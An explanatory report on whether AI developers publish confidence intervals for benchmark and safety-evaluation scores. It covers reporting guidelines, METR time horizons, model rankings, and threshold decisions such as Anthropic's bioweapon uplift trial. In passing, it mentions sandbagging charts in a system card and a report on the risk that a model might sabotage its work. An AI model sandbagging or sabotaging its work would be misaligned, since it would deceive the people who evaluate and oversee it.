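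Readers may not be able to tell what an error bar means even when it is labelled. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and points out that it could describe either a standard error or a confidence interval. "Within problems" may also mean that Anthropic resampled only the model's repeated attempts at each problem, in which case the bars would measure randomness in the answers and leave out uncertainty from the choice of problems. By Wang's figures, such a bar on SWE-bench Verified would be about 40% too narrow for judging performance on new tasks.

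### Why the figures for news and AI are not comparable

The 16% of benchmark papers and Hullman's 3% of charts are based on different units, so they don't show that AI researchers report uncertainty five times as often. Bean and colleagues counted any paper with at least one statistical test, while Hullman counted individual charts. If each of 100 papers had ten charts, and 16 of the papers showed uncertainty in two charts each, the rate would be 16% by paper and 3.2% by chart.

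The two counts also used different criteria for evidence of uncertainty. Hullman accepted plots of raw data, which are not statistical tests, but nothing expressed only in words or tables. Her rule would include the sandbagging charts in the Astra card but exclude the brackets in the jailbreak table, OpenAI's statements about statistical significance, and the count of 60 in 499 runs. Readers can still get an interval directly from the brackets, and from the 60 in 499 with a short calculation.

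The way the samples were selected could have raised or lowered the figures. Reed and colleagues chose cards with unusually detailed reporting, so interval reporting was probably rarer among developers as a whole in spring 2025. Hullman's 2019 sources were also specialists in data. A proper comparison would apply the same definition of uncertainty to news charts and developers' charts from the same period. So far, the evidence supports only the looser conclusion that both groups often publish estimates without intervals, and that AI developers, at least in their most detailed documents, more often give the number of questions or runs from which a reader could calculate one.

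## Why developers leave intervals out, and who asks for them

There appears to be no published survey or interview study in which AI developers explain why they leave out intervals. The best direct testimony is a blog comment by Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI. The economist Ilan Strauss and the publisher Tim O'Reilly had asked the statistician Andrew Gelman why AI evaluations so rarely report uncertainty. Gelman published the question on his blog in February 2025 and said he knew too little about the field to answer it. In a reply quoted in Strauss's follow-up, *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), Sanders said he didn't think there was "any deep answer". He blamed "bad historical convention", laziness and the need to write for a worldwide audience, and added that OpenAI does measure error bars internally.

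This is one employee's informal comment, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI and weaker evidence about other developers. Most other explanations are inferences from what developers publish and how they work.

### Reasons that journalists also gave

Nearly half of the chart makers in Hullman's 2019 survey said they had no access to information about the uncertainty. That can rarely be true of an AI developer, because it has every answer its model gave. The exception is a score copied from a rival's announcement, and even then the developer could calculate a basic interval from the score and the number of questions.

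Lack of statistical skill is also a weaker explanation for developers than for newsrooms. Miller, who published the standard formulas in 2024, works at Anthropic. According to *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022), many computer science students take a course in probability but learn only the basics of statistics for data analysis. Still, a developer large enough to train a leading model can hire a statistician, and Wang has published typical noise levels for many benchmarks so that testers can judge significance without designing their own statistical test.

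The harder problem may be deciding which interval to print. Sanders gave the example of GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, with three topics, 150 questions and ten answers to each question from one trained model. Suppose the model scores 80%. The margin of error could be:

- 2 points, if the developer treats all 1,500 answers as independent
- up to 6.4 points, if it treats the 150 questions as the sample
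- about 25 points, if it treats the three topics as a sample of all sciences and the model scored 70%, 80% and 90% on them

None of these margins includes the variation between training runs, which nobody can measure from a single model. Most readers want to know how the model would do on similar questions in the same subjects, so the second margin suits them best. Developers can address the ambiguity by explaining the interval, so it is a weak reason to leave the interval out, especially if they have already chosen a method for internal use.

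Two of Sanders's reasons closely match what chart makers told Hullman. Writing for a worldwide audience is similar to their most common reason, which was fear of confusing readers. Following convention is similar to the norm of omission that Hullman described, and some of her designers' teams had also calculated uncertainty without publishing it. Some testers may also not think of a score as an estimate. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that testers often treat language models as if they always gave the same output, although their answers vary.

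Journalists also mentioned deadlines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) says that developers' in-house teams and outside evaluators work under intense time pressure because companies release models on aggressive commercial schedules. It links this pressure to errors and misjudgements, but not specifically to missing intervals. A basic interval takes seconds to calculate, but agreeing on a method and explaining it could take much longer.

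### The story of progress

Some journalists left out uncertainty to protect a story's message, and 17% of the chart makers in Hullman's study didn't want their data to look questionable. AI developers have an obvious commercial reason to share these concerns, but none appears to have expressed them publicly.

The best evidence for this motive is indirect. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, but 63.2% of these appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities, sometimes within the same company. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use these benchmarks less as standard measurements than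 as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress that helps them in the market.

An interval could spoil such a story by showing that a new model's lead might be due to chance. But Baack and colleagues did not count intervals, so their study can't show how often announcements left them out or why. They also excluded model cards, the longer documents where developers are more likely to give statistical details.

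Researchers could test this explanation by comparing large and small leads. An interval casts little doubt on a 30-point lead but a lot on a 2-point lead, so developers who wanted to protect the claim that their model is ahead would print intervals more often beside large leads. If they left intervals out from habit, the size of the lead should make little difference. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discussed statistical significance for some declines but not for a small gain, which partly fits the first pattern, though one card is too little evidence to settle the matter.

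### Cost, small tests, crowded tables and rivals

Developers may also leave out intervals because repeated runs are expensive. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI research conference, gives this as its example of an acceptable reason for a paper to have no error bars. It is a good reason when researchers would have to train a model several times to measure the variation, but a poor one when a developer tests a finished model, because a single run on a few hundred questions is enough to calculate an ordinary interval.

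Developers may also leave intervals out when their private tests are small, though this is conjecture. On a test of 30 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Readers most need the interval when it is this wide, but a developer might worry that it would make the test look worthless, much as some designers feared that uncertainty would show their data didn't support the message.

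Developers may also leave intervals out to avoid crowding their tables, though there is no direct testimony from them on this. A table that compares five models on 20 benchmarks has 100 scores, and intervals would add 200 numbers. But the margin of error depends mainly on the number of questions. On a 500-question benchmark, it is 4.3 points for a score of 60% and 3.5 points for a score of 80%, so a developer could write "±4 points" once beside the benchmark's name. That would show readers roughly how uncertain each score is, though not how uncertain the differences between models are.

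A developer may also hesitate to print intervals if its rivals don't, because its results would look less certain than theirs. One of Hullman's respondents described this problem among analysts who advise politicians. The harm to a developer's credibility may be smaller than developers fear, since van der Bles and colleagues found that numerical ranges had little effect on trust in the source of a figure. But they did not test AI scores or show readers a rival's figure without a range.

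Strauss argues that no single company has a strong reason to develop testing standards because, like a public good, they benefit everyone no matter who pays for them. If he is right, developers would leave out intervals even if they had nothing to hide. To fix this, he wants the industry to agree on common standards that eventually become compulsory.

### Who asks for uncertainty

Four sets of guidelines cover much of the field. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used to rate three system cards, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. NeurIPS has a checklist for research papers submitted to it. Canada's AI safety institute published advice for evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a document from ISED, the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry. The European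 Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers developers of general-purpose AI models, and its safety chapter covers those whose models could pose large-scale, or "systemic", risks.

| Guidelines | What they ask for | Are they binding? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | "uncertainty measures" and the number of runs | No |
| Conference checklist | Error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other information about statistical significance | Authors must answer the question, but may answer no |
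| Canadian advice | Confidence intervals in "almost all evaluations" | No |
| EU code | A safety margin that takes account of "uncertainties" in the risk assessment | Only on developers that sign it |

The Canadian institute makes the most direct request for confidence intervals. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. It says that if another model scores 87, there might be no statistical reason to believe that either model is better, because their intervals overlap.

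Checking whether intervals overlap is an unreliable test, but a better one would also find no significant difference here. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. "No reason" is still too strong, because with a flat prior and independent errors, the second model has about a 79% chance of being better, which is enough for a risk-neutral buyer with no switching costs to choose it.

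NeurIPS rejects papers without a completed checklist, but authors can answer "no" to the question about error bars and give a short reason. Those who answer "yes" should say what kind of variation the bars show, how they calculated them, and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) states that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. The mandatory checks for benchmark papers concern anonymity, code and data, not intervals. The checklist applies only to papers submitted to the conference, so a developer that publishes a system card on its own website doesn't have to complete it.

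STREAM is aimed at system cards, but its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, such as cybersecurity. They also ask for results under alternative testing conditions, which can reveal variation that an ordinary interval misses.

The EU code has the closest connection to a law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

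Developers that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by the safety chapter. The report must include all relevant test results and explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The list does not mention confidence intervals, and five samples are too few to calculate a useful one. Even with five correct answers, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 57% to 100%.

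A developer might still need an interval to justify its safety margin. In the earlier safeguards example, a score 10 points below the threshold justified leaving out safeguards after the larger test but not after the smaller one. A developer that treated the two results as equally safe would be taking little account of uncertainty. This is an inference from the code's wording, though. The code also lets developers state their overall risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", and its example of uncertainty in an assessment is a failure to draw out the model's full ability, not sampling error.

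### Whether practice has moved

Developers may now be reporting uncertainty more often. In March 2025, Strauss wrote that system cards generally still lacked intervals or measures of robustness. In 2026, Arawjo wrote in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that he had recently seen more error bars from developers, and that Anthropic "seems to have remembered them". OpenAI's card for Astra includes 95% intervals for some results. But nobody has counted intervals consistently over several years, so it is unclear how large any change is or whether the guidelines caused it.

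Greater openness about uncertainty would also go against a wider trend towards less disclosure. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of developers' transparency that averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025, and on which flagship developers fell 9 points in a year. The index measures many kinds of disclosure, so a developer could report more intervals while its overall score fell.

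### The case against a blanket demand

Some researchers think developers and conferences already pay too much attention to sampling error. In *standard error of what now*, the computer scientist Recht (2025) describes how a short question about error bars on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist grew into a long paragraph of instructions by 2024. He sees no evidence that these rules improve the papers. He also thinks statistics add little to a test such as AIME, which has 15 mathematics questions, because researchers can look at the answers, and a model that solves even one problem is interesting.

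That argument works when the question is whether a model can do something at all. One successful cyberattack proves the model can carry one out, so no interval is necessary. The argument works less well for failures. If a model fails all 15 tasks in a test, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 20%, according to the Wilson interval, and looking at the answers may not reveal that.

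Recht's stronger objection, in *metascience of pull requests* (2025), is that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. Systematic errors push a score in one direction however many questions the test has. A developer who agrees could leave out intervals in good faith, but Recht works outside the companies, and no developer appears to have given this reason.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, but the AI judge mistakes a quarter of its harmful answers for refusals. The measured refusal rate would be about 85%. With 100 requests, the 95% interval would run from about 78% to 92% and include the true rate. With 2,000 requests, it would run from about 83% to 87%. The larger test would look more rigorous, but a reader who trusted its interval would be almost certain that the true rate was above 80%.

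Choosing which results to publish can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 benchmarks, the models are equally good on all of them, and each difference has a standard error of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the five best results, the average gain will be about 2.4 points. An ordinary interval beside each result would not correct for that selection.

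The objection came up in a discussion of *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (Hullman, 2025), where one commenter wrote that error bars create "a facade of rigor" when they leave out most of the uncertainty. Hullman shared the worry and didn't think significance tests were the answer. But she replied that critics who offer no alternative seem to accept that uncertainty "can continue to be an afterthought". She wanted some way to hold researchers to the evidence, because they often claim that a new method is better in general after testing it in only a few settings.

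A score without an interval can also look more precise than it is. In the example of the faulty judge, a reader who sees only "85%" has no warning about either kind of error. Van der Bles and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support, since people who saw a single figure thought it was more certain than people who saw a range did. But the participants were members of the public. An experienced engineer might treat a bare score as a rough guide and become overconfident only after seeing a narrow interval. No experiment has tested this with AI scores, so the disagreement partly depends on what readers assume when a developer says nothing about uncertainty.

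In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, Gelman (2025) calls the NeurIPS checklist "ridiculously detailed" and sees good statistical reasons not to care about the endpoints of a confidence interval. But he argues that one bad checklist doesn't make statistics useless for AI, and that people shouldn't form their views merely by opposing foolish rules.

The false-precision objection is strongest against a rule that accepts any error bar as proof of a good test, and weaker against the guidelines that require more than an interval. The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to disclose how far people checked the work of AI judges. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that conference papers claiming an advanced model is safe should state the uncertainty from causes such as limited access, changes to the model and differences between testing and real use. With a note such as "covers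 the choice of questions only" beside an interval, readers would know that the total uncertainty is probably larger.

Recht proposes instead that researchers share their code, data and models so that others can check their results. That could reveal a faulty judge, which an interval cannot do. But developers can't safely publish every question from a biological-weapons test, and many don't release their models. They could still publish the interval and the number of questions, because neither would help anyone build a weapon.

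## Cases in which AI scores with intervals were used

Without an experiment on AI scores, the nearest evidence comes from people who have publicly explained what they concluded from a score with an interval. These cases can't show what the same people would have concluded without the interval. People may also quote a range they ignored, or allow for one they don't mention. At most, a case can show whether the range appears in a person's stated reasons and whether the conclusion fits it.

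### METR's time horizons

METR publishes some of the most widely quoted scores in AI, and their intervals are very wide. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would take, not how long the model works, and fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) analyzed the assumptions behind this method. The tests had about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. To calculate a 95% interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore accounts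 for the grouping of tasks, unlike many intervals on AI scores.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because METR had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. METR (2026) had added more long tasks in January, which lowered the upper end of the interval for the previous model, Opus 4.5, from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR used estimated times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and most of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above 16 hours.

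In its March analysis, METR also examined errors that the interval leaves out. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Excluding the few public tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five of them. Each change generally kept the estimate inside the published interval, but most lowered it, so readers should not assume that the unmeasured errors are equally likely to raise or lower the estimate.

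### What forecasters did with the range

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, has given the clearest account of using one of these intervals. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) quoted the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and wrote that she did not take the estimate of about 12 hours literally. She looked instead at the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. She also considered larger projects outside METR's tests, such as AI agents writing a C compiler, and raised her end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours.

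The interval seems to have affected how Cotra used the evidence, since she gave its width as a reason to distrust the exact figure. She still made a large change to her forecast. The interval alone gave her little reason to do so, because it covered her whole original range of 15 to 40 hours, and its lower end was close to the roughly five hours METR had measured for Opus 4.5. The results on individual tasks were more informative.

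METR calculates each model's interval separately, so a reader who wants to know whether Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 needs an interval for the difference, as with benchmark scores.

*The Autonomous Frontier*, a book chapter from Zero Shot Press, gives METR's first time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The chapter attributes the interval's width to the limits of METR's tasks "rather than genuine uncertainty" about whether the model could manage twenty-hour sessions, and adds that "the central estimate was clear". This misreads the interval, which shows how genuinely uncertain METR was about the model's horizon because its tasks were limited. The chapter also treats the horizon as the length of time a model can work, which METR explicitly says it is not.

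Many forecasters care less about one model's horizon than about how quickly horizons double. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared a doubling time of about 135 days that year with 185 days in 2024, and used the difference to revise his expectations about future AI. If horizons double every 4.3 months, overestimating one by a factor of two shifts such a forecast by only 4.3 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers the progress expected from about 5 months before its release to about 11 months after. The interval can therefore help someone forecasting the next decade even if it looks useless to someone deciding what to delegate to the model.

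Two reanalyses give some support for relying on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as known. The data also fit several paths of growth, and that interval applies only if growth is exponential.

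An interval in hours also doesn't show that some doublings of an AI's time horizon are much harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

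### What news reports kept

In November 2026, METR published new results that included much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. It gave no interval for either figure. In March, METR had said that the choice of tasks alone often made a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. If that is still true, the true length could be anywhere from half a working week to two working weeks.

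Faisal also left out that a time horizon normally refers to tasks the model completes only half the time. That matters at least as much as the interval to a manager who might give a model a week's work. He did include two of METR's warnings, that most of the human times were estimates and that few tasks tested judgement. His readers would know that the measurement had weaknesses, but not how much those weaknesses could change the figure.

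Even a complete interval would not have covered the largest disagreement that month. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with internal OpenAI and Google data on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling similar tasks, whereas Naam compared different kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

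News reports also dropped the range from another METR estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) kept the range in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) said only that AI might be accelerating progress "by a factor of two", which omits the range and credits AI with the whole increase.

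Across the range, a year of progress at the old rate would take about nine months at 1.3 times the speed, six months at twice the speed, and four months at three times. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong, but he based his main conclusion, that full automation of AI research might be less than a year away, on what he called a "naive extrapolation". He did not work out how the date would change at either end of the range. Readers could hardly check the range either, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

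### Rankings and ties

An evaluator can use intervals to set a ranking, so that readers see their effect without interpreting them. Visitors to Arena, the public ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena, vote between answers from two anonymous models, and Arena converts the votes into scores. Under its established rule, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% intervals are entirely above its own. The table applies this rule to three invented models.

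| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1495 to 1505 | 1 |
| B | 1492 | 1487 to 1497 | 1 |
| C | 1484 | 1479 to 1489 | 2 |

B ties with A for first place because their intervals overlap. C is second because its interval is entirely below A's, although it overlaps B's. Judging by overlap is strict. If the errors are independent, A's lead over B is 8 points plus or minus about 7, which excludes zero, yet the two models tie. The lead is small in practice, since an 8-point advantage on Arena's scale means winning about 51% of votes.

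In November 2026, Epoch AI described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as roughly tied at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, so for an employer applying that standard, it made no difference whether the top two were tied or one was slightly ahead.

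On the same index, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. A two-point gap deserves caution because it is about as large as the margin on a single score. Yet Epoch has not always called such a gap a tie. In a summary of earlier results, Lee wrote in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra "tops" the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164, and gave no interval. The headline of Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* also presents a two-point lead as a win.

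Other evaluators named a single leader in November, but they used different tests, so their results did not contradict Epoch's tie. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra "takes the crown" on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, though they called it bad at software engineering. If each task were scored only as pass or fail, the margin of error could be up to 7 points on an overall score and about 22 points on a single field, which has 19 tasks on average. Conclusions about software engineering alone would therefore need a much larger gap between models' scores.

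Buying advice can also rest on a small lead. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for companies, calls the use of ordinary computer software Astra's "clearest technical win". It cites Astra's score of 72.6% on the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, against 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, and gives no interval. By Wang's rule for two models that answer the same questions, a 2.4-point lead is statistically significant only on a test of about 1,400 tasks or more. The lead is also over Opus 5 rather than Fable 5.1, the model the guide is about, and an interval would not have revealed this more basic problem. The guide also mentions that Astra finished desktop tasks in about 47% less time than its predecessor, which is not a comparison with Fable 5.1 either.

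### Anthropic's bioweapons trial

A developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has larger consequences than a ranking. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to prevent people from stealing the model or using it to help make weapons of mass destruction. The evidence in the system card included a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while another also used a version of Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people.

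The internet group scored 25% ± 13 points on average, and the Opus 4 group scored 63% ± 13 points. Anthropic divided the second average by the first and reported an "uplift" of 2.53 times. It had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was just inside the acceptable range, but the groups were so small that the true uplift could easily have been outside it.

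How uncertain the uplift was depends on what the 13 points measure. If they are the standard deviation of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average is 13/√9, or 4.3 points. The standard error of the uplift on a logarithmic scale is then approximately

√( (4.3/63)² + (4.3/25)² ) = 0.19

This gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.6 times. If the 13 points are already the standard error of each average, the interval is about 0.8 to 7.6 times. The first interval includes the 2.8 threshold, and the second includes both thresholds. With a flat prior on the logarithmic scale, the true uplift had about a 29% chance of being above 2.8 in the first case and 43% in the second. Under the earlier rule for unequal losses, either probability would justify the safeguards if wrongly leaving them out were at least three times as bad as adding them unnecessarily.

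Anthropic did add the ASL-3 safeguards, which fits the uncertainty, but its public explanation did not mention the spread of the scores. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out because the model's relevant knowledge and abilities had continued to improve. It also had results from several other biological tests. The trial's wide interval may have influenced the decision, but the published reasons don't show that it did. The interval also does not account for uncertainty about whether a written plan is a good measure of the ability to carry it out.

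### Ruling a capability out in 2026

Anthropic faced a similar decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, this time without a useful interval. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that those tests could no longer help rule this ability out. More questions of the same kind would have narrowed the intervals around its scores but not shown whether it had the ability, because a model can reach the top of such a test and still be unable to do the job.

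To judge whether the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 16 is 0% to 19%. This interval estimates the share of similar employees who would answer yes, not the probability that the model had reached the threshold, because all 16 could have made the same mistake.

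Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but it still published the report that its policy required for models that had, on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for models more capable than Opus 4.5 because it expected them to come close enough to the threshold to make the judgement difficult. Doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold therefore affected Anthropic's actions, although that doubt came from the limits of its tests and not from a published confidence interval.

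OpenAI did not need a range to decide in September to treat GPT-6 Astra as having High biological capability. One of Astra's two scores on the tacit-knowledge test was above the threshold and the other was below it, but the model scored above the threshold on two other tests even when refusals counted as wrong.
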